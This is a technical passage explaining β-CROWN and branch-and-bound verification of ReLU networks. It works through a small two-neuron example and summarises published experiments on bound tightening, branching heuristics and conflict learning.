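Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the tightest. At every point in the subproblem, the β terms, like the relaxations, can only lower the formula, so the final linear function never exceeds f there. Minimising that function over the whole box, which contains the subproblem's region, can only lower the result further. It is therefore safe to stop optimising β early, as with α.

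The linear function need not lie below f outside its subproblem. For the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0 with β = 1, the function is 0.5x₂ + 0.25, which equals 0.75 at (−0.5, 1), below f's value of 2.25. With β = 3, it is 2x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 0.25, which equals 4.75 at (1, 1), above f's value of 0.75. This is harmless because (1, 1) belongs to the other subproblem, which has its own bound.

Setting β = 0 removes the extra terms and leaves the plain CROWN bound, with the split neurons treated as linear. For a fixed β, the amount of computation grows with network size as it does in CROWN. Each split neuron uses one multiplier, and the other neurons use none because S is zero there.

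### How to find a good β

For a fixed α, suppose first that a, P, q and c do not change with β. At each input x, the expression inside the minimum is then linear in β. The function g is the minimum of these linear functions over all x in the box, so it is concave. It is also piecewise linear, and its graph has no second, lower peak where an uphill search could get stuck.

This argument needs a qualification in deeper networks, where a, P, q and c can change with β. A multiplier from a later layer changes the coefficients on earlier neurons, and the sign of a coefficient determines which line replaces an unstable ReLU. If an earlier neuron has the coefficient −1 and a split term adds β to it, the verifier uses the upper line when β is below 1 and the lower line when β is above 1. Once every unstable neuron has been split, there are no lines left to choose, and Wang and colleagues rely on concavity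 in that case to show that gradient ascent can reach the best β. When the search also adjusts the slopes α, the bound contains products of these slopes and multipliers from deeper layers, so the joint problem is not concave in general.

The direction of each step has a simple meaning. With one hidden layer, let x* be the corner of the box where the current linear function is lowest. The slope of g in the direction of βⱼ is then

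Sⱼⱼ zⱼ(x*).

The slope with respect to βⱼ is positive if x* is on the wrong side of split j, so the search increases βⱼ. If x* is well inside the permitted side, the slope is negative, and the search decreases βⱼ until it reaches zero. At a corner of g, where the slope jumps, the search can use any value between the slopes on either side, which is why the method is called supergradient ascent.

Wang and colleagues search with Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the size of each variable's steps to its recent gradients. They run 20 iterations for each bound, starting with learning rates of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β and multiplying both by 0.98 after every iteration. The projection sets any negative βⱼ to zero. As with α, the software used to train networks computes the gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say on the public page for their code, *β-CROWN*, that this is why the optimisation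 takes little computation.

If there is only one constraint and it is linear in the input, the best β can be found without gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues show that g then has breakpoints only where an input coefficient passes through zero. Sorting these breakpoints and finding where the slope of g turns from positive to negative gives the exact maximum in about n log n operations for n inputs. They point out that this is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, in which one fills a sack with the best-value items and may take fractions of them. With several constraints, their method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

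### The four leaves

Splitting on z₂ as well as z₁ divides the box into four subproblems. They are the leaves of the search, since neither neuron is unstable any more and nothing remains to split. Within each leaf the network is exactly linear. Writing the sign of z₁ first and the sign of z₂ second, the bounds without β are:

| Leaf | f on the leaf | Minimum over the box | Where the minimum occurs |
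|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | −x₁ + 1.75 | 0.75 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ |
| (+, −) | x₁ + x₂ + 1.75 | −0.25 | (−1, −1) |
| (−, +) | −2x₁ − x₂ + 1.75 | −1.25 | (1, 1) |
| (−, −) | 1.75 | 1.75 | everywhere |

Two leaves remain unproved even though there is no relaxation error. In (+, −), the minimum is at a point where z₁ = −2, but the leaf requires z₁ ≥ 0. In (−, +), it is at a point where z₁ = 2, but the leaf requires z₁ ≤ 0. Plain CROWN has no neurons left to split, so running it longer wouldn't help.

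Xu and colleagues had proved that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds may remain undecided even after splitting every ReLU. They attributed this mainly to contradictory splits that the verifier does not detect. The two failing leaves here contain no contradiction, since (−0.6, 1) belongs to (+, −) and (0.6, −1) belongs to (−, +). Ignoring the half-spaces is therefore enough to cause the failure.

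Each leaf now has two multipliers, β₁ for the split on z₁ and β₂ for the split on z₂. In the leaf (+, −), S₁₁ = −1 and S₂₂ = +1, so the formula is

x₁ + x₂ + 1.75 − β₁(x₁ + x₂) + β₂(2x₁ + x₂).

With β₂ = 0, its minimum over the box is 1.75 − 2|1 − β₁|. The bound is tightest at β₁ = 1, where both input terms cancel and leave the constant 1.75. This is the exact minimum of f on the leaf, since f = z₁ + 1.75 and z₁ ≥ 0 there.

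In (−, +) the signs are reversed:

−2x₁ − x₂ + 1.75 + β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(2x₁ + x₂).

With β₂ = 0, the minimum is 1.75 − |β₁ − 2| − |β₁ − 1|. It rises from −1.25 at β₁ = 0 to 0.75 at β₁ = 1, and stays at that value until β₁ = 2. With β₁ = 1, the formula is −x₁ + 1.75, which is lowest at x₁ = 1.

The knapsack view gives the same answer. The value at the corner (1, 1) is −1.25, but x₁ + x₂ is positive there, so we have to lower a coordinate until the sum reaches 0. Lowering x₁ by one unit raises −2x₁ − x₂ by 2, while lowering x₂ by one unit raises it by only 1. We therefore lower x₂ from 1 to −1, which raises the value by 2, to 0.75 at (1, −1), where the network has its true minimum.

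The remaining two leaves need no help from β:

| Leaf | Bound without β | β₁ | β₂ | Bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (+, −) | −0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| (−, +) | −1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (−, −) | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |

All four bounds are positive, so the property holds on the whole box. The smallest of them, 0.75, is also the exact minimum of f.

Gradient ascent doesn't have to reach β₁ = 1, because the proof requires only valid bounds above zero. In both failing leaves, g rises by 2 for each unit of β₁ until β₁ = 1, while its slope with respect to β₂ is −3, so β₂ stays at zero. When the gradient is constant, each Adam step is as long as the current learning rate. Starting from β = 0 with the settings of Wang and colleagues, β₁ reaches 0.147 after three steps, and the bound for (+, −) becomes positive. The leaf (−, +) takes 15 steps, when β₁ is about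 0.65 and the bound about 0.06. After all 20 steps, β₁ is about 0.83, so both bounds are valid and positive but below their best values.

### Splits that contradict each other

In larger networks, some combinations of splits rule out every input. Suppose one neuron has the pre-activation p = x₁ + x₂ and another has r = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The splits p ≤ 0 and r ≥ 0 cannot both hold, because r is always less than p. Plain CROWN would still compute a bound for this empty subproblem, and if the bound were negative, the verifier would keep splitting it.

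The multipliers expose the contradiction. Giving both splits the same multiplier t adds

tp − tr = t(x₁ + x₂) − t(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = t

to the formula. The inputs cancel and a positive constant is left, so the bound rises without limit as t grows. Once it passes zero, the verifier discards the subproblem, and rightly so, since there is no input in it that could violate the property. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a short search may stop before the bound has risen far enough. The empty subproblem then stays in the queue and costs time, but it cannot lead the verifier to declare a false property proved.

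## Does β-CROWN match linear programming, and when does it do better?

Before Beta-CROWN, verifiers usually enforced the split constraints by solving each subproblem with a linear programming (LP) solver, which finds the exact minimum of a linear function under linear constraints. LP solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues proved that a propagated bound with the right α and β equals the LP's minimum. This bound can exceed the LP's minimum if the verifier also recomputes the bounds on the hidden neurons after each split, though they found this too slow for their own searches.

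### The linear program

The LP treats every pre-activation z and every ReLU output ẑ as a variable, alongside the inputs. It minimises f under these constraints:

- every input coordinate stays within ε of its original value, and z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ in every layer;
- ẑ = z for a neuron that is always on, and ẑ = 0 for one that is always off;
- ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z and ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for an unstable neuron without a split;
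- ẑ = z and z ≥ 0 for a neuron split to "on", and ẑ = 0 and z ≤ 0 for one split to "off".

The three inequalities for an unstable neuron enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. The verifier has to compute the constants l and u beforehand.

The LP has two apparent advantages over plain CROWN. It uses both lower bounds on a ReLU's output, 0 and z, while CROWN can use only one, and it excludes points that violate a split.

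In the two-neuron network before any split, the LP sets ẑ₁ as low as it can, to max(0, z₁), and ẑ₂ as high as it can, to 0.5z₂ + 1.5. It therefore minimises

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25,

which is lowest at (1, −1), where it equals −0.25. After a split on z₁, the LP's minimum is −0.25 in both branches, at the same point. The best choices of α and β gave exactly these three bounds.

### Why α and β reach the same minimum

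The agreement follows from the LP's dual, which has a multiplier for each constraint. As in the Wong–Kolter dual, every permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum. If the LP has a solution, the best choice gives that minimum exactly.

For an unstable neuron, let μ be the multiplier of ẑ ≥ 0 and γ the multiplier of ẑ ≥ z. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives

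(μ + γ)ẑ ≥ γz, or ẑ ≥ αz with α = γ/(μ + γ).

CROWN's adjustable lower line is thus a weighted average of the LP's two lower lines, so tuning α recovers what CROWN seemed to lose by keeping only one. If μ and γ are both zero, the bound doesn't use a lower line for this neuron, and α has no effect. In the two-neuron network, ReLU(z₁) has coefficient 1 in f, so μ and γ add up to 1 at the best solution. The best slopes, from 0.5 to 1, are therefore the best values of γ.

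The β values are the multipliers of the split constraints. The multipliers of the layer equations follow the same backward recursion as CROWN's coefficients, and the sign of each coefficient determines whether an unstable neuron uses its upper line. Only α and β remain free. By Theorem 3.2 of Wang and colleagues, the dual objective is then the same function g(β) that came from bound propagation, with the same a, P, q and c.

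Corollary 3.2.1 follows in two steps. An LP solver's best multipliers can be converted into values of α and β, which give Beta-CROWN the same bound, so its best bound is at least the LP's minimum. Conversely, every permitted α and β corresponds to a permitted set of multipliers, so no Beta-CROWN bound can be higher than that minimum. Hence, for fixed l and u,

max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 of g(α, β) = the LP's minimum.

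### What a short search gives up

The corollary applies to the best α and β, which a search may not find. The dual is a linear program in its original multipliers, so a solver can reach its optimum. But the problem is not concave in α and β in general, so gradient ascent can stop before reaching that optimum.

The 20 Adam steps that Wang and colleagues use can also be too few to reach the LP bound. In the leaf of the two-neuron network with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, they reach a bound of 1.41, while an LP solver would return 1.75. Both bounds are positive, so either is enough to verify the leaf. But if the LP's minimum were only slightly above zero, 20 steps might give a negative bound, and the verifier would have to split again.

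Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches without splits on seven networks, using 200 test images for each. Their CROWN-OPT optimises the slopes for the output and the hidden neurons, but has no β. They also ran an LP solver with hidden-neuron bounds from plain CROWN, and again with those from CROWN-OPT. The table gives the verified accuracy in percent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10:

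| Network | LP, bounds from CROWN | LP, bounds from CROWN-OPT | CROWN-OPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 3.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 24.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

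The last two columns are identical. With the same hidden-neuron bounds, the LP solver reached the same verified accuracy as gradient ascent but took far longer. This is good evidence that a short search for α is enough. The bounds themselves may still differ, because verified accuracy depends only on the sign of each bound. The experiment also used no splits, so it doesn't test how well the search finds β.

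The first two columns show how much the hidden-neuron bounds can affect the LP's results. With better bounds, the LP verified 28 images instead of 7 on the MNIST network, but at most two more on each CIFAR-10 network.

### New bounds for the hidden neurons

Wherever l and u come from, the LP has to treat them as constants. If they were variables, the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) would contain products and quotients of variables, and the problem would no longer be linear. Bound propagation doesn't have this restriction, because a hidden pre-activation is just the output of a shorter network. Wang and colleagues therefore apply Theorem 3.1 to each hidden neuron as well:

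l = max over 0 ≤ α′ ≤ 1 and β′ ≥ 0 of g′(α′, β′),

where g′ is the propagated bound on that neuron's z. The same calculation for −z gives the upper bound u. The slopes α′ and multipliers β′ are separate from the α and β for the output, and each hidden neuron can have its own.

In the two-neuron network this is enough to complete the proof after a split on z₁. So far, both branches have used the old range of [−3, 3] for z₂. But if z₁ ≥ 0, the input (−1, −1), where z₂ = −3, is no longer in the subproblem. To find the new lower bound on z₂, subtract β′z₁, which is never negative in this branch:

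z₂ ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − β′(x₁ + x₂) = (2 − β′)x₁ + (1 − β′)x₂.

The minimum over the box is −|2 − β′| − |1 − β′|. It rises from −3 at β′ = 0 to −1 at β′ = 1, stays there until β′ = 2, and then falls. The range of z₂ is now [−1, 3], and the second neuron's upper line becomes 0.75z₂ + 0.75. With the first neuron on, the bound on f is

f ≥ z₁ − (0.75z₂ + 0.75) + 1.75 = −0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1 ≥ 0.25.

The branch z₁ ≤ 0 excludes (1, 1), where z₂ = 3. The same calculation for −z₂, this time adding β′z₁, lowers the upper bound on z₂ from 3 to 1. The upper line becomes 0.25z₂ + 0.75, and

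f ≥ 0 − (0.25z₂ + 0.75) + 1.75 = −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 1 ≥ 0.25.

| Branch | Range of z₂ | LP with the old range | New bound, β = 0 | New bound, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | [−1, 3] | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | [−3, 1] | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both branches are now proved without splitting z₂, even though z₂ is still unstable in each. The output bound doesn't need its own β, because the range of z₂, computed with β′, already accounts for the split.

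This example goes slightly beyond Equation 11 of Wang and colleagues, which, as printed, bounds a neuron using only splits in earlier layers. Here z₁ and z₂ are in the same layer, but the argument is still sound because −β′z₁ cannot be positive anywhere in the branch z₁ ≥ 0, whichever layer z₁ is in. The paper's introduction also pairs two neurons from one layer, where one has the pre-activation x + y and a split on the other requires x − y ≥ 0. In that case, new bounds on x + y would be no tighter, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the split and x + y still ranges from −2 to 2.

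So Beta-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the LP, but only if the LP's hidden-neuron bounds are fixed. One could instead compute those bounds layer by layer, solving two LPs for each hidden neuron with the same splits. By Corollary 3.2.1, no choice of α′ and β′ gives a narrower range than those LPs do, and narrower ranges only shrink the triangles, so this procedure would be at least as tight as Beta-CROWN. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes such a procedure and notes that a practical network may need millions of LPs. Its experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

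### A larger and harder search

Optimising every hidden-neuron bound takes a very large number of variables. Each neuron needs one set of slopes for its lower bound and another for its upper bound, and each set contains a slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. For L layers of d neurons, Wang and colleagues put the total at O(L²d²). A network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, all unstable, would need 20 million slopes.

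They reduce the total to O(L²d) by sharing α′ and β′ among all the neurons in a layer, which leaves 20,000 slopes in this example. The bounds remain valid, but slopes that suit one neuron may give loose bounds for another. Xu and colleagues had gone further by using one set of slopes for all hidden and output bounds, which requires only O(Ld) variables.

The joint problem is also non-convex. (For a maximisation, this means that the function isn't concave.) The two-neuron network already shows why. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, with β = 0 and β′ between 0 and 1, the lower bound on z₂ is 2β′ − 3, and substituting it into the upper line gives a final bound of

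3/(3 − β′) − 1.25.

This equals −0.25 at β′ = 0 and 0.25 at β′ = 1. A concave function with those values would be at least 0 at β′ = 0.5, but this one is −0.05, so it isn't concave. It still rises all the way to β′ = 1, so gradient ascent can reach that point. In a larger network with many such terms, gradient ascent may stop at a point that is only locally best.

None of this affects soundness, because every permitted α′ and β′ gives valid ranges for the hidden neurons. In the example, β-CROWN proves the branch once β′ exceeds 0.6.

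### Tighter bounds or more subproblems

Recomputing hidden-neuron bounds reduces the number of splits, but the verifier has to do it for every subproblem. In the two-neuron network, both methods happen to take six bound computations. With the old range for z₂, the verifier bounds f in two branches, fails to verify either, splits each on z₂ and bounds f in the four resulting leaves. With new ranges, it computes a lower bound on z₂, an upper bound on z₂ and a bound on f in each of the two branches.

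As networks grow, recomputing every hidden neuron's range soon requires more bounds than splitting again. The "Base" CIFAR-10 network in a common benchmark has 3,172 ReLUs, so recomputing their ranges could require 6,344 bounds per subproblem, while one more split requires only two new bounds on f.

This is why Wang and colleagues compute the hidden-neuron bounds once, before the first split, and then update only those of the split neurons. Their appendix says the program can recompute all the bounds for each subproblem, but that this required too much computation on the networks they tested. Keeping the old bounds loosens each result but lets the search get through many more subproblems, which worked better overall for most models.

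The initial bounds are computed before any split, so they involve α′ but not β′. Joint optimisation with β′, which can give tighter bounds than the LP after a split, therefore seems to have played little or no part in the paper's main searches. In each subproblem, the bound on f could at best equal the bound from an LP with the same hidden-neuron bounds.

Good initial bounds still helped. Wang and colleagues ran their verifier with and without joint optimisation on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Joint optimisation cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on the Base network and from 91 to 78 seconds on Wide. On Deep, an easier case, it cut the average number of subproblems from 100 to 41, but the average time rose from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds. For some small fully connected MNIST networks, they found it worthwhile to use up to 80% of the time budget to tighten hidden-neuron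 bounds with a mixed-integer solver before splitting.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) found a similar trade-off when tightening the output bound. Its method uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle and improves the bound step by step, so the number of iterations sets the balance between speed and tightness. On the same three networks, the average results were:

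| Iterations | Base: time, subproblems | Wide: time, subproblems | Deep: time, subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 s, 10,449 | 163 s, 2,402 | 200 s, 2,710 |
| 600 | 360 s, 4,806 | 181 s, 1,404 | 148 s, 1,062 |
| 1,650 | 463 s, 7,485 | 286 s, 1,635 | 251 s, 1,119 |

Increasing the iterations from 100 to 600 cut the number of subproblems by about half or more on Base and Deep, and saved time. On Wide it cut them by about 40%, which was not enough to offset the extra work. Using 1,650 iterations took longer than using 100 on all three networks.

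Verifiers still differ on this choice. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) puts a new bounding method into Beta-CROWN's search and keeps that method's own multipliers fixed at their initial values throughout the search. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes tightening neuron bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search tree. Zhou and colleagues aim to do this with less computation, using the splits to tighten hidden-neuron bounds without a full new propagation.

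## How does branch and bound reach a definite answer?

A bound either proves the property on a subproblem or leaves that subproblem open. Branch and bound keeps a list of the open subproblems and splits them until the list is empty, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time or memory.

### The search loop

Wang and colleagues set out the search in their Algorithm 1:

1. Bound the whole problem. There are no splits yet, so the verifier tunes only the slopes α. This gives a lower bound L on the margin. The corner of the box where the final linear function is lowest is a real input, and running the network on it gives an upper bound U.
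2. Stop if L is at least zero, which proves the property, or if U is negative, which refutes it. Otherwise put the problem on the list of open subproblems.
3. Take up to n subproblems off the list and choose one unstable neuron in each.
4. Split each subproblem in two, with the chosen pre-activation at or above zero in one child and below zero in the other.
5. Bound all the children together on the graphics processor, tuning α and β for each.
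6. Discard every child whose lower bound is above zero and put the rest on the list.
7. Set L to the smallest lower bound on the list and U to the smallest margin found, then repeat from step 3 unless one of these settles the question.

The batch size n depends on the network. On a card with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for some small CIFAR-10 networks and 8 for a residual network.

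The loop can also end when the list reaches a maximum length, which limits memory use, or when U and L are closer together than a tolerance δ. If L is still slightly negative and U slightly positive at that point, the minimum is very close to zero but its sign is unknown. The pseudocode has no time limit, but the experiments did, and a timeout also leaves the property undecided.

On the two-neuron network, step 1 gives L = −0.25 and U = 0.75, so the verifier has to split. The number of subproblems it then needs depends on which neuron it picks. The numbers below are the best lower bounds, with the range of the unsplit neuron left as it was:

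```
   z₂ first                      z₁ first

    −0.25                          −0.25
    /   \                       /         \
 z₂≥0   z₂<0                z₁≥0           z₁<0
 0.75   1.75               −0.25          −0.25
                           /   \          /   \
                        z₂≥0   z₂<0    z₂≥0   z₂<0
                        0.75   1.75    0.75   1.75
```

Splitting z₂ first finishes the proof in two subproblems, and neither needs β. Splitting z₁ first takes four subproblems, two of which need β to raise their lower bounds above zero.

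### Stopping early

Suppose the verifier splits on z₁, then splits only the z₁ < 0 branch on z₂, and runs out of time. It has discarded two subproblems with bounds of 0.75 and 1.75. The branch z₁ ≥ 0 is still open, with a bound of −0.25. Every input in the box belongs to one of these three subproblems, so the margin is at least −0.25 everywhere.

The same reasoning applies whenever the search stops. An input in a discarded subproblem has a positive margin, and an input in an open one has a margin no lower than that subproblem's bound. The lowest open bound is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin for the whole box. Further splitting cannot lower it, provided each child keeps its parent's bound when its own is worse. Wang and colleagues use this bound to run their complete verifier as an incomplete one with a time limit. A negative bound leaves the property unproved but limits how far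 the margin can fall below zero.

### Why the search has to end

Theorem 3.3 of Wang and colleagues states that Beta-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete. It is sound because every bound is valid and the subproblems cover the input box, as in the argument about early stopping.

To see why branch and bound is complete, suppose the root has N unstable neurons and the verifier keeps splitting until none is left. This produces at most 2ᴺ leaves. Within each leaf, the network and every pre-activation are linear in x, so each split is a linear constraint. The LP for the leaf therefore contains no relaxation, and its minimum is the true minimum of f on the leaf.

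Beta-CROWN can reach the LP's minimum at each leaf, because only β is left to choose and the bound is concave in β. An uphill search that converges finds the best β, and by Corollary 3.2.1 the bound at that β equals the LP's minimum. The smallest of these minima over all the leaves is the exact minimum of f over the box, and its sign determines whether the property holds.

The proof assumes that the search for β converges, which 20 steps of Adam do not guarantee. The learning rate for β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2% per step, so under a constant gradient a multiplier could never pass 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. Wang and colleagues suggest a line search for the leaves, which tries different step lengths instead of fixing them in advance.

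In practice this rarely matters, because most runs finish or time out before splitting every unstable neuron. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs, the faster of the two versions created about 208,000 branches per property on average. Splitting 18 neurons in every possible way would produce 262,144 leaves.

### Sign patterns that no input produces

Some of the 2ᴺ leaves are empty. Add a third neuron to the two-neuron network, with pre-activation z₃ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and add its output to the margin:

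f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) + 1.75.

The property still holds, since the new term is never negative. But z₁ and z₃ always add up to −0.5, so they can't both be non-negative.

Branch and bound may still create the leaf where all three neurons are on. Plain CROWN treats f there as z₁ − z₂ + z₃ + 1.75 = −2x₁ − x₂ + 1.25 and minimises it over the whole box, which gives −1.75 at (1, 1). CROWN then cannot settle the leaf, because no neuron is left to split. Xu and colleagues needed an LP solver for such cases. It enforces z₁ ≥ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0 and finds that no input satisfies both.

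With β, the contradiction appears in the bound, as it did earlier for the splits p ≤ 0 and r ≥ 0. Giving both splits the same multiplier β adds −βz₁ − βz₃ = 0.5β to the formula, so the bound becomes −1.75 + 0.5β, which grows without limit as β increases. This cannot happen on a subproblem that contains an input, because the bound can never exceed the margin at that input. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a lower bound above the known upper bound as a sign that the subproblem is empty.

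The leaf can be discarded once its bound is above zero, which would require multipliers above 3.5 if all three were equal. Gradient ascent instead raises only the multiplier for z₃, because at (1, 1) the split on z₃ is violated by 2.5 while the other two splits hold. The bound passes zero when that multiplier reaches 0.7, which takes 17 of the 20 steps.

### Which neuron to split

BaBSR, a widely used rule, chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bound. It computes the estimates from quantities that are already available, such as the neurons' pre-activation bounds and biases, and picks the neuron with the highest score. Trying every unstable neuron would be the surest way to choose, but it requires two bound computations per candidate. In the two-neuron network, an estimate of this kind gives z₂ the higher score because its upper line adds a constant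 error term of 1.5 to the formula, while the lower line for z₁ adds none.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR only to shortlist candidates. It then computes quick bounds for both children of each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest improvement. Trying z₂ would give positive bounds for both children. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the Base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000.

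Li and colleagues choose the neuron from the point where the current bound fails. Let x* be the corner of the box where the linear lower bound is lowest, and z* the neuron's pre-activation at that point. If A is the coefficient on the neuron's output in the propagated formula, the score is

|A| · (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)) if A is negative, and 0 otherwise.

At (1, −1) in the two-neuron network, z₁ has a positive coefficient and scores 0, while z₂ scores 1, so the rule picks z₂ without trying any split. It ignores neurons with positive coefficients because their error comes from the lower line, which the search for α can already adjust.

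A neuron with a narrower range can be the better one to split. In an example from Li and colleagues, one neuron ranges from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. At the failing point, the first has z = 8, where its upper line is 1 too high, and the second has z = 0, where its upper line is 2 too high. If their coefficients are equal, the second neuron is therefore the better one to split.

They built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. Each cell gives the average number of branches and the average time:

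| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The new rule did very well on Deep, but on Wide it was worse than BaBSR on average. Its median on Wide was slightly lower (4 branches against 5), so a few hard properties account for the worse average. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three. Leaving out the lower-line error still seems right. On the Base properties that both versions solved, the score above needed 578 branches on average, while a score that included the error needed 43,855.

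### Looking further ahead

FSB looks one split ahead. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generalize this to several splits in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Their version for α,β-CROWN takes 15 candidates from BaBSR, simulates a split on each and then a second split in both children, and scores the results. Because this is slow, they use it only in the first five rounds of the search, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and then switch to FSB.

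The score has to reward progress in both children, since the verifier must prove both. One version counts the neurons that become stable, a in one child and b in the other, and computes ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one child and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3. For α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues combine a similar formula with a measure of how much the bounds have tightened.

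Among the true properties that needed branch and bound on six image networks, α,β-CROWN solved 413 with lookahead and 411 with FSB. Lookahead mainly improved speed, reducing the average time on every network by between 8% and 22%, going by the reported averages.

The paper's headline figure, up to 57% more solved instances, comes from a different verifier, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that runs on ordinary processors. In one benchmark, Marabou solved 47 of 235 instances with lookahead and 30 without. On the MNIST networks the gains were small, and in two cases lookahead solved slightly fewer. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. One easy instance went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a hard one went from 538 to 66 seconds.

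### Learning from finished branches

When a verifier discards a subproblem, it has learned that no counterexample has that combination of ReLU states. Such a combination is a *conflict*. In the example with three neurons, "z₁ on and z₃ on" is a conflict. If r₁ and r₃ stand for the states, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the verifier can record it as

r₁ + r₃ ≤ 1.

α,β-CROWN collects inequalities of this kind with a method called BICCOS and applies them throughout the search tree, including in subproblems where it has not split those neurons yet. Short conflicts are more useful than long ones. A conflict that lists every split on the way to a leaf excludes little besides that leaf, while one with two neurons may rule out a quarter of all the combinations.

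Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, shorten conflicts by finding which neuron states force others. Before the search, their method fixes each unstable neuron first on and then off, running a quick bounding pass for each state. If fixing neuron 1 on makes neuron 3 stable and off, the method records that implication. It can then drop "3 off" from any conflict that also contains "1 on", because the first follows from the second. A SAT solver, a program for true-or-false constraints, also checks each new subproblem against the collected facts and immediately discards any that contradicts them.

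On four benchmarks with 200 properties each, α,β-CROWN proved 414 properties with this method and 405 with BICCOS alone. The preparation took at most 6% of the running time. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the verifier proved only two more properties. As with lookahead, Marabou improved the most, proving 137 MNIST properties instead of 102.

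Fixing a neuron as active and then as inactive can show that another neuron is stable in both cases, and hence stable everywhere. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because they considered it unsound, since CROWN's bounds can get looser when the hidden-neuron ranges tighten. Davis and Wu prove that the step is sound with any sound bounding method, because a looser bound is still valid, and so is a range that covers the valid ranges for both cases. Their argument appears to be correct.

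A verifier can also reuse conflicts from one run in later runs. To find the largest ε at which an image is robust, a user runs the verifier repeatedly, trying a smaller ε after each counterexample and a larger one after each proof. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse the conflicts from runs with a larger ε. These remain valid for a smaller ε because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, so it can't contain a counterexample that the larger one lacks. Conflicts from a smaller box may not hold in a larger one, so the method doesn't reuse them there.

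Elsaleh and colleagues tested this technique in Marabou on 1,000 MNIST images. The average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the search finished in time for 185 images, up from 160. They say the technique would work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but they have not reported results for α,β-CROWN.

### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also leave the neurons alone and cut the input box in half. On the two-neuron network, cutting at x₁ = 0 is enough. For x₁ between 0 and 1, the new ranges are [−1, 2] for z₁ and [−1, 3] for z₂, and with α = 1 the bound is

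f ≥ z₁ − (0.75z₂ + 0.75) + 1.75 = −0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1 ≥ 0.25.

For x₁ between −1 and 0, the same calculation with α = 0.25 gives a bound of 1. Each half is still a box, so the quick formula for the minimum fully accounts for the constraint and β is not needed. A smaller box can also narrow the ranges of many neurons, but the verifier has to recompute those ranges to benefit.

Input splitting scales poorly with the number of coordinates. Halving each coordinate once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072. A verifier wouldn't have to split every coordinate, but with so many, each split usually removes only a tiny part of the uncertainty. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for splitting neurons on image networks, and regard input splitting as effective for low-dimensional control problems. Input splitting also has no fixed last level,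 unlike neuron splitting, which ends with at most 2ᴺ leaves. It eventually reaches an answer if the minimum margin is nonzero, but may run forever if the minimum is exactly zero.

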